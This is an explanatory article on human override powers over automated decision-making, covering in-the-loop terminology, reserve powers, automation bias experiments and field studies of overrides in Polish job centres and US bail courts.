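# Human override and reserve powers over automated decision-making

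## What is a human override, and when is it a reserve power?

A human override is the power of a person or institution to reverse, block or stop what an automated system does. Public bodies and companies use automated systems to assess claims for social benefits, screen job applicants, approve credit and support medical diagnoses, and they commonly keep someone in a position to intervene. Some of these systems use AI and others apply fixed rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, counts both as automated decision-making in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It also advises organisations to treat software that only makes recommendations as if it made the decisions itself when staff rely on it heavily.

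Many overrides are rarely used. This may be because the system works well or because the safeguard has stopped working. If an organisation cannot tell which, it has little idea how much protection its override provides.

### One agency, three overrides

A hypothetical benefits agency uses software that decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 100 of them wrong. Ten officials each have the power to change any decision, and the agency's director can suspend the software altogether. If the officials split the work evenly, each is responsible for 10,000 claims a year, of which about ten are wrong, or about one every five weeks.

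In a case override, a person changes one automated decision and the software keeps running. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), describes software that treats a large sum as a sign of fraud when the claimant has only misplaced a comma, an error that a person would quickly recognise. An official who corrects that claim makes a case override. European law requires such a power for some systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the EU's AI Act, under which the overseer of a high-risk system can "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation.

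Suppose the comma error turns up in forty claims in the week after a software update. Correcting those forty would not prevent the error in later claims, so the director suspends the software until someone repairs it. This is a system stop. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists the power to do this separately from the power to override single decisions, and calls it "stop-the-line" authority. The EDPS would give operators this authority and protect them from reprisal. In the invented agency only the director holds it, so an official who spots the pattern has to persuade her first. She has reason to hesitate, because a week's suspension delays nearly 2,000 claims, of which the software would normally get about two wrong.

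A shutdown order comes from a public authority with legal power over the agency, such as a data protection regulator, and requires the agency to suspend the software or restrict what the software may decide. It can have the same practical effect as the director's stop, but the organisation that benefits from keeping the system running no longer makes the choice. The authority will usually know less about the software than the agency does.

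An appeal differs from all of these because the person affected starts it. A claimant who disputes a refusal asks the agency or a tribunal to look again, and whoever hears the appeal has to respond. An official with a case override can act without a complaint, for example to correct a payment that the software wrongly granted, which the recipient is unlikely to contest. AP draws a similar distinction in data protection law between human intervention that is part of making the decision and intervention that a person may claim after an automated decision. An appeal may lead to the same correction as a case override, but an agency that handles appeals well can still have officials who never review a decision on their own initiative.

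### What "in the loop" means

Discussions of oversight usually describe the overseer's place with labels built on the word "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in a case and produces a decision. The simplest way to tell the labels apart is by what the person must do before the decision takes effect.

With a human in the loop, a decision takes effect only after a person approves or corrects it. In a social benefits example from datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, software extracts data from the documents, checks them against other records and drafts a decision, which an employee then reviews and signs. With a human on the loop, the decision takes effect unless someone monitoring the system steps in. A human in command sets the system's purpose, limits and acceptable level of risk, and may suspend it, but need not take part in individual decisions or monitor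 the system continuously. Some writers add "out of the loop" for systems that run without direct human intervention. The invented agency's officials are on the loop, since they may change a decision but need not look at it, and its director is in command. If the agency required the officials to sign every claim, they would be in the loop.

Usage is less settled than this suggests. *Human Agency and Oversight* gives the 2019 wording of the EU's expert group on AI, which defined "in the loop" as a capability to intervene in every decision cycle and added that this is often neither possible nor desirable. The group's definition of "on the loop" includes intervention during the system's design. Out-Law, a legal news service, paraphrases the group's "in the loop" differently, as intervention at every stage of the AI lifecycle. A deployer, the organisation that uses a system to make decisions,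 can therefore claim a human in the loop and mean any of several arrangements.

The labels also leave out how much the person can change. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use a model from the theory of computation, treating the machine as a program that may consult a human at certain points. They then ask whether the human's answer can alter the result. In "trivial monitoring" the person can only let the process continue or halt it. In "endpoint action" the person makes one real choice at the end, and in "involved interaction" the machine and the person pass the work back and forth. A route planner that offers a driver a single route to accept or reject involves trivial monitoring, while one that offers several routes allows an endpoint action. By this test, an official whose signature is required on every claim, but who can only sign or decline, is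 doing trivial monitoring, whatever the agency calls the role. Chiodo and colleagues still regard the ability to halt a process as a crucial safety role.

The distinction can have legal consequences. AP warns that a decision may still count as "solely automated" if human assessors can consider only the data the algorithm used.

### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss who can always reverse her subordinate has formal authority, but she will often refrain from using it if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

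Their model makes this precise. A boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed boss picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite, which is worth a fraction α of *B* to her on average. She accepts, since choosing blindly could be worse. Her expected payoff is therefore

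*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of informing herself.

The subordinate's preference determines the outcome with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although the boss always keeps her right to overrule him. In this model, it is sensible for the boss to rubber-stamp his choice when she is uninformed, and she loses little by doing so when α is close to 1.

The role of information in this model carries over to software. An official who properly examines one claim in fifty has real authority over 2% of the decisions, and the software has it over the other 98%. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, and ten thousand claims a year, or about 45 each working day, would seem to create both. The subordinate's motive does not carry over, because he has a career to think of and works harder when his boss interferes less, which is not true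 of a claims system.

### When an override is a reserve power

Constitutional lawyers use the term "reserve power" for a discretionary power that a head of state holds but rarely uses. Davidson (2025), in *Uncertainty and the Exercise of Reserve Powers*, describes it as a power to act without or against ministers' advice, within limits set by convention. An override of an automated system is a reserve power in the same sense if someone has the right to intervene but normally abstains, and exceptional conditions justify using it.

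Each feature excludes some forms of human involvement. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group, but EDPS notes that the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied, so it held no override. The requirement that a reserve power normally go unused excludes an official who must sign every claim and one who rewrites a tenth of them, because both take part in ordinary decision-making. The power must also be limited to exceptional conditions, such as a jump in the error rate or evidence that the software applies an unlawful rule, which excludes a director who may suspend the software whenever she dislikes a week's results.

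The director's system stop fits the definition easily, and so does a regulator's shutdown order if the regulator ordinarily leaves the agency alone. Case overrides are harder to classify because the answer depends on whether we count interventions by week or by decision. If the officials corrected all 100 wrong decisions and nothing else, they would intervene about twice a week across the agency, which hardly seems exceptional, but they would leave 999 of every 1,000 decisions untouched. Counting by decision makes more sense because officials can choose whether to intervene in each claim, and by that count this is a reserve power.

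The EDPS holds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly is deficient and should not go into production until its owner has dealt with the risks. If deployers followed that advice, people would seldom use most of the overrides that remained.

### Why an override goes unused

A good reason for an override to go unused is that the system is right. It decides 99,900 of the agency's claims correctly, and an official who leaves those decisions alone is doing the job properly.

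Another explanation is that the overseer defers without checking. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it. EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 introduced a tool for predicting reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. This alone does not show a failure, since officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. Deference becomes a problem when the overseer would have agreed with any output.

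The remaining explanation is that the overseer is unable or afraid to act. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used software that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override the result, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Overseers may also lack the necessary skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reliable intervention becomes harder as systems grow more capable, because automation leaves people least prepared for the rare cases in which they matter most. Even without an explicit ban, an official may worry about overruling an output that later proves correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overseers should know they may override, and that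 doing so should not harm their careers where managers measure staff by throughput.

In practice these explanations overlap. Under Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, staff were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices, but EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. These staff deferred to the system because they were under pressure. An official who learns that corrections are unwelcome may also eventually stop looking for errors.

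A log of overrides cannot show which explanation holds. Three quantities lie behind it: the error rate, the catch rate (the share of wrong decisions that the overseer overrides) and the false-override rate (the share of right decisions that the overseer overrides). The override rate, the share of all decisions that the overseer changes, combines them:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-override rate.

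The log records only the left-hand side, a single number that depends on three unknowns. Suppose the agency's officials overrode the system 20 times last year. Any of the following histories would produce that figure.

| What happened | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions noticed | Wrong decisions changed | Right decisions changed | Overrides in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software improved | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
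| Officials seldom checked | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Officials checked but seldom dared to act | 100 | 90 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Officials acted on mistaken hunches | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A log with no entries at all is just as ambiguous, since it fits flawless software, inattentive officials and frightened ones.

Independent re-examination of past decisions would help show whether the software had improved. EDPS suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, for instance 10%, and tracking the error detection rate alongside the override rate. A random tenth of the agency's claims would contain about ten wrong decisions if the software still made 100 errors a year, and about two if it had improved. Appeals are a poorer guide because people the software wrongly pays have little reason to complain.

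Even a perfect audit could not distinguish the table's two middle histories, because they differ only in what the officials noticed. To tell them apart, the agency would have to find out what its staff noticed and chose to leave alone. It could ask them in conditions where they can answer safely, or place known errors among the claims and have officials record their doubts as well as their corrections.

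## Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

People often miss the machine's errors, though the share they miss varies widely with the task and the person checking. An agency's own records seldom show that share, but researchers can measure it in experiments by showing people an output known to be wrong and counting how many accept it.

The experiments also differ from real oversight in how often errors occur, which probably makes overseers look better than they are. Participants see wrong outputs often, in some experiments about half the time, while an official at the invented benefits agency sees one in every thousand claims. Other research suggests that people are worse at noticing errors when they are that rare, but much of that research did not involve AI.

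### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads people into two kinds of error. Psychologists call following a wrong output an error of commission. For example, the software marks an honest claim as fraudulent, and the official refuses it even though the bank statements on file support the claimant. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it. For example, the software approves a claim that relies on a payslip from a company that closed years ago, and the official lets the payment through because no warning appeared. Both errors count as automation bias because the official could have found the mistake by checking the available evidence, which would not be true of a perfect forgery.

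The usual reference for the two errors is *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), an experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Volunteers monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, and some had a computer aid that tracked the same instruments and recommended actions. The aid was highly reliable but not perfect. Volunteers who had it missed events when it failed to prompt them, and followed recommendations that other, accurate instruments contradicted. Volunteers without the aid monitored the instruments better. Both groups had the same instruments, so the aid seems to have made people read them less.

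An overseer's place in the loop affects which error is the greater danger. An official who must approve each decision always sees an output and may follow a wrong one. An official on the loop sees only occasional warnings, so she typically errs by missing something the software did not flag (an omission error). Recent experiments provide more evidence about the first situation than the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research for policymakers, cites evidence of omission errors from aviation and monitoring tasks, but that evidence concerns automation that did not use AI.

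People also reject correct outputs, which researchers call algorithm aversion. This raises the false-override rate, whereas automation bias lowers the catch rate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling overseers to be more suspicious may therefore help them catch wrong outputs but also lead them to reject more correct ones.

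### Why people stop checking

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute both errors to how people divide their attention. Someone with several jobs gives less attention to the one that a machine handles well, which is usually sensible. Each time she skips a check and nothing goes wrong, she has a little more reason to skip the next. Eventually, perhaps without ever deciding to trust the machine, she looks at the underlying evidence too rarely to catch a fault, or looks at it without taking it in. They found the problem in both experts and novices.

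An overseer of a reliable system gets little reward for checking it. If one claim in a thousand is wrong and the errors fall at random, an official who re-examines 100 claims has about a 90% chance of finding nothing to correct. After 500 claims, the chance is still about 61%. She also has telephone calls and appeals to deal with, and if she neglects those, she will notice the consequences the same week.

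Divided attention is probably only part of the explanation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that most research links automation bias to multitasking, but that researchers have also found it in people with a single task, perhaps because checking an output can itself be hard. Bengio and colleagues add that some people think the system's judgement is better than their own. A lighter workload would help an official who is too busy to check, but would do little for one who sees a discrepancy and assumes that the software must be right.

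### How often people follow wrong advice

The largest of the recent experiments tested whether people accept more errors when disagreeing takes work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had staged the AI's suggestions and controlled which were wrong. Each participant saw ten suggestions, of which the first three were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and some could earn a bonus for accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the eight combinations of these conditions.

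Participants who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong figures. Offering a bonus had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was participants' attitude to AI, measured in a separate survey a week earlier. Sceptics detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation relied on it too much.

We can be fairly confident that the extra work caused the first result, because the researchers assigned it at random. They could not assign attitudes, and sceptics may be more careful people. It is also unclear whether the extra work lowered the catch rate by making participants notice fewer errors or by making them keep quiet about errors they had noticed. Many organisations create the same imbalance by letting staff accept a decision with one click but asking for a written reason when they change it.

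To test whether training helps, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye.

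Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. These figures cover all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. Kahn and colleagues found rates of 18.2% and 8.3% when they counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups. These rates are more useful for estimating a catch rate, but they leave out participants who had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice.

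Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military and AI training may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets may also have been better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing when there are two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer her own answer to the AI's. The gap remained after an adjustment for practice scores, so skill at the task may not fully explain it. Timing may also have contributed, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people's experience with AI changed a good deal in between.

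The cadets may also just be less willing to change their minds, since they switched less often whatever the source of the advice. If so, they should also have rejected more good advice, but Kahn and colleagues found that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That comparison is hard to interpret. The number of trials is close to the number of easy rounds in which participants would have received any AI advice, which suggests that it includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

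Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to do a familiar task, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts worked first unaided and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI system. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI support, or about 7%, an expert who had been right unaided gave a wrong answer that matched the AI's error.

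The denominator again includes cases in which the AI was right, so experts followed the AI's errors more often than 7% suggests. But the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. Pathologists vary considerably in such estimates, and the study had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so some experts might have changed their answers anyway. The result resembles earlier medical research, in which wrong advice overturned right judgements in 6% to 11% of cases, according to Rosbach and colleagues.

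With no time limit, the experts' average error still fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 with the AI's help. But experts crossed the 25% threshold, which determines what happens to a patient, to agree with the AI 67 times, and only 29 of those changes were improvements.

The experts made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown. There were 19 harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in those cases was higher with the countdown, at 28 percentage points compared with 19. With so few cases, this difference in error is only suggestive.

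The experts seldom adopted the AI's estimate outright. Their final answers weighted their own earlier estimate at about 0.55 and the AI's at 0.44, and poor AI estimates still influenced them, though less. With those weights, an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would move to about 29%, across the line. She might reasonably feel that she had corrected the AI. A person who changes an automated decision may therefore still be influenced considerably by a wrong output, even though a log of overrides would record the change as independent judgement.

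### Knowing about a fault

Participants in these experiments had to work out for themselves that an output was wrong. A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in full in 2025, made this much easier by warning people about the software. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

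The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants, who added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to, and earned more if that applicant had performed well or repaid more. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest from a "fair" AI that did not. The researchers told the generic AI's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told the fair AI's users that relying on it would prevent this.

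The warning did not change how often people followed the advice. The generic AI strongly favoured men, and human oversight did not prevent the resulting discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. German professionals tended to prefer German applicants, and Italian professionals tended to prefer Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues found that some overrode the fair AI's suggestions to suit these preferences. These were false overrides, at least if we regard the fair AI's output as correct.

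A professional whose pay depended on choosing strong performers had a reason to follow the generic AI even if they noticed it was unfair, because it predicted performance better. In the researchers' own checks, it was about 91% to 92% accurate, against 85% for the fair AI, although both figures may be too high because there was no separate test set. In interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

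The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that ran the study, concluded that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for overseers who have an incentive to accept a biased recommendation and no instruction to reject it, but it does not show what they would have done under a firm rule against discriminatory choices. An official at the benefits agency may therefore know that the software treats some claimants unfairly and still approve its decisions, particularly if the agency rewards her for something else.

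### Experts and their own work

Researchers disagree about how common automation bias is among people who know their job. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed experiments on AI that helps people analyse data. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Several of the nine gave online workers problems they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant training but gave them work unlike their own, such as labelling medical articles by topic. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task that matched their job, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind.

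Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no incentive to check the AI properly, because they were online workers who wanted to finish quickly rather than doctors with patients to think about. This is plausible, but they reached it by sorting a small number of existing studies that also differ in other ways. Most of the studies that found bias asked for predictions, which are harder to check than a diagnosis. Those that found no bias may also have had too few participants to detect it.

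Beck and colleagues found that paying people for accuracy did not consistently help, which suggests that lack of incentive is not the main cause. It could still be, because a small bonus is a poor substitute for professional responsibility.

The pathology study fits the survey's pattern reasonably well. Its experts were doing routine work and were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first judgement, and those with more years in the field relied on the AI less. An older study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), fits less well. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast images with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, but the most experienced were affected least, so expertise appears to reduce automation bias without removing it.

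Organisations may also overlook the limits of expertise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites evidence that experts rely too much on AI when they work slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an AI agent to write in an unfamiliar language. Similarly, an official may know benefit law thoroughly but have little experience recognising the mistakes a particular program makes with scanned documents. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that tired users sometimes look only at the parts of a text or image that the AI has highlighted. A reviewer who does this could judge those parts well and still miss a problem that the AI failed to highlight.

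According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people also rely more on an AI if they see its recommendation before forming their own view. The West Point participants all gave an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. But officials at the benefits agency see the software's decision as soon as they open a claim, so even well-trained officials might follow errors more often than the cadets did.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

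There is some evidence that people become worse at catching errors as a system becomes more reliable. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. This finding does not show how well people catch errors when a system errs once in a thousand cases. To answer that, we have to combine several lines of research, only some of which involve AI.

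Attention declines while people wait for something to happen. In the classic demonstration, from the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps as the session went on. Psychologists have studied this decline ever since, but the claim that it affects people overseeing AI is mostly an inference. Judging ten aircraft or 20 tissue images does not take long enough to show it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* relies partly on programmers' own accounts, including one that calls supervising coding agents stultifying, and on reports of users who stop reading what they approve.

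An official who handles 45 separate claims a day may also stay more attentive than someone watching a dial, because she has something new to read with each claim and can take a break between them. Someone who monitors a fully automated process by watching a screen for alerts is more like the person watching the dial.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are actively searching for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images, and the participants missed a much larger proportion of rare targets than of common ones. One reason is that people who seldom find anything learn that "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer, so they stop searching sooner.

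This effect differs from the decline in attention over a long session because it can occur in a short session with few targets. Rest breaks alone would therefore not prevent it. It could easily affect an official who opens every claim and looks for problems, since she will hardly ever find one. But the evidence comes from visual search, and checking a benefit claim involves reading and reasoning as well as looking. An experiment with 10 or 20 cases per person cannot reproduce an error rate of one in a thousand, so the size of the effect on overseers of AI is unknown.

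A falling catch rate does not necessarily make people worse off. Suppose the agency improves its software and it makes 20 errors a year instead of 100, but the officials' catch rate drops from 80% to 30% because errors have become so rare. The officials used to correct 80 errors a year and miss 20, and now they correct six and miss 14. Claimants are still better off, although the officials now contribute very little. But if the agency assumed that its officials still caught 80% of errors, it would expect only four a year to get through, not 14.

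People also lose skills they do not use. Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave a human operator to watch the process and take over when the automation fails. An operator who no longer runs the plant by hand gradually forgets how. Yet failures tend to occur in unusual conditions, when running the plant by hand takes more skill than normal. The operator must also act without having followed events closely, and may need time to find out what state the plant is in.

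Bainbridge's argument involves two losses, which an organisation might have to address separately. Skill fades over months or years of disuse, while even a highly skilled person can lose track of the current situation within a single shift. In the benefits agency, an official who has not assessed a claim from scratch for two years may no longer recognise an implausible income history. A colleague who would still recognise one may not know which records the software consulted or what it did with them, and would have to work this out before she could judge the result.

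Loss of skill is the part of the argument with the most direct evidence from AI. Bengio and colleagues describe a 2025 study of clinicians who used AI to help find tumours during colonoscopies. Three months after the AI was introduced, their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by about 6%. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as changes in the patients or the clinicians' workload, and Bengio and colleagues call for further studies. They also cite a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI had lower scores for critical thinking. This evidence is weaker because the participants assessed themselves, and people who think less critically may use AI more.

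The colonoscopy study measured how well clinicians found tumours, not whether they noticed the AI's mistakes. The two are closely linked here, because a clinician who cannot see a tumour unaided will not notice that the AI has missed it. The link is weaker when an overseer can check an output without being able to produce it. For example, an official who has forgotten how to assess a whole claim might still recognise a wrong total by adding up the figures.

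*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. It cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what the agent would do, and that code was correct if it passed automated tests. These shortcuts save time when the agent works well, but developers who take them get less practice inspecting code and become less familiar with the code they are supposed to review. The paper has no experiment of its own, and the claim that agents progressively weaken their overseers' ability to catch errors is still largely a prediction from earlier kinds of automation.

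Stopping a system can also be more disruptive when officials have lost skill. If the agency's director suspends the software, officials who are out of practice will process claims by hand more slowly and make more mistakes, which gives her another reason to hesitate.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills needed to oversee it. Comparing the same people before and after the AI's introduction would not detect this problem. The agency would have to compare recent recruits with officials who learned to assess claims before the software was introduced.

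## Do overrides improve decisions in working institutions?

In most of the workplaces studied, overrides did not improve decisions on average and often made them worse. But some staff made better decisions than the software, and child-welfare workers in one American county resisted scores that a technical fault had made wrong. The software in these studies dates mainly from the 2010s and was fairly simple, often just adding up points, so the findings are a weaker guide to the systems institutions are adopting now.

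Researchers who study courts or job centres, unlike those in a laboratory, rarely know for certain which outputs were wrong, so they need another way to tell good overrides from bad ones.

### Job seekers in Poland

Counsellors in Poland's employment service rarely used their power to override the profiling software in use from 2014 to 2019. The software assigned each job seeker one of three "profiles", which determined what help they could apply for. About a third were assigned the third profile, for which job centres had almost nothing to offer. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the software scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor obtained the rest in an interview. Job seekers had no right to appeal their profile, so the counsellor's power to change it was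 their main protection inside the job centre.

Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, according to early ministry figures. Nearly half of counsellors (49.3%) had done so at least once, which suggests that lack of awareness was not the main obstacle. Accepting the result took no extra effort, but counsellors who changed it had to type a justification and saw a warning that the software recorded every change, which the ministry could inspect. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and in 2015 most interviews lasted four minutes or less, or about 15 seconds a question. Staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article from a group that monitors automated decision-making.

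The ministry's count does not show whether the changes were right, but the software probably made many more mistakes than counsellors corrected. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. The data about job seekers were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. A tool built this way is unlikely to have put more than 99% of people in the right group.

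In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Yet in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found from interviews, documents and statistics that even critical staff were reluctant to override the system. Some worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

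They could do this through how they recorded answers. The software's list of 22 obstacles to finding work, for instance, did not include homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she entered "too much competition" if a homeless client lacked only an address, and poor job-seeking skills if the problem was hygiene. Some counsellors made sure that such a client ended up in the third profile whatever the software calculated. Human judgement therefore probably affected far more than 0.58% of cases, but much of it was not recorded as an override, and it did not always help the job seeker.

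Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, compared the algorithm with the law behind it and found discrepancies that came largely from decisions by the ministry and the employment service. A counsellor who corrected one person's profile did not change the rules, so the discrepancies remained for everyone else.

Institutions outside the job centres eventually ended the system. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the Human Rights Commissioner referred it to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the Tribunal ruled against it, holding that parliament should have decided which data the tool could use. The government then abolished profiling.

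### The outcome nobody sees

Even a careful audit might not have shown which Polish overrides were right, because nobody can observe how a job seeker would have fared if assigned to a different profile. Nearly every field study of overrides has the same problem.

When judges override software that recommends whether to release defendants before trial, court records contain evidence about the overrides that free people but very little about those that detain them. If a judge releases someone against the software's advice and the police arrest him again, her mistake is plain. If she detains someone the software recommended releasing, nobody learns whether he would have fled or attended every hearing, because he is in jail. An employer likewise never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

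Studying only the defendants whom judges released can make the software seem better than it is. If judges are good at identifying risky defendants, they will have detained some of the riskiest people the software would have released. Those who remain in the data will then be safer, on average, than the full group the software would have released.

The gap in the evidence can be large enough to allow almost any conclusion. In a study of bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) first assumed that none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released, then that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

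### Bail judges

To narrow that range, Angelova and colleagues used the nearly random assignment of judges to defendants arrested at about the same time and place in a large city in the eastern United States. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

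Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, rejecting 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. Overrides were therefore part of their ordinary work and not a reserve power.

The method works roughly as follows. Since chance largely decides who gets which judge, all judges see similar defendants. Take everyone whose risk score is below some cut-off, and imagine that a judge who releases 80% of this group sees misconduct from 10% of those she releases, while one who releases 90% sees 11%. If the trend continues, a judge who released the whole group would see about 12%. This is also the rate the algorithm would produce if it released everyone below that cut-off. Repeating the calculation for other cut-offs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at any level of leniency, and each judge can then be compared with it:

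effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

The release rate has to be the same because judges override for two reasons. One judge may agree with the algorithm about who is riskiest but want to release more people than its designers did. She will override often, but her effect will be zero. Another may disagree about who is riskiest, and her effect will be negative if she predicts risk better than the algorithm and positive if she predicts it worse.

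On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm. With 83% of defendants released, that is about 20 more people per 1,000 cases who missed court or were arrested again. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by overriding at random. Angelova and colleagues also reported in the 2025 journal version that 90% did worse.

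The better judges overrode about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After such a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, her release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points, according to a chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

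The study shows that some judges are skilled at overriding, but a court could not use it to restrict overrides to those judges. The estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the skilled ones reliably, even though each judge had about 600 cases on average.

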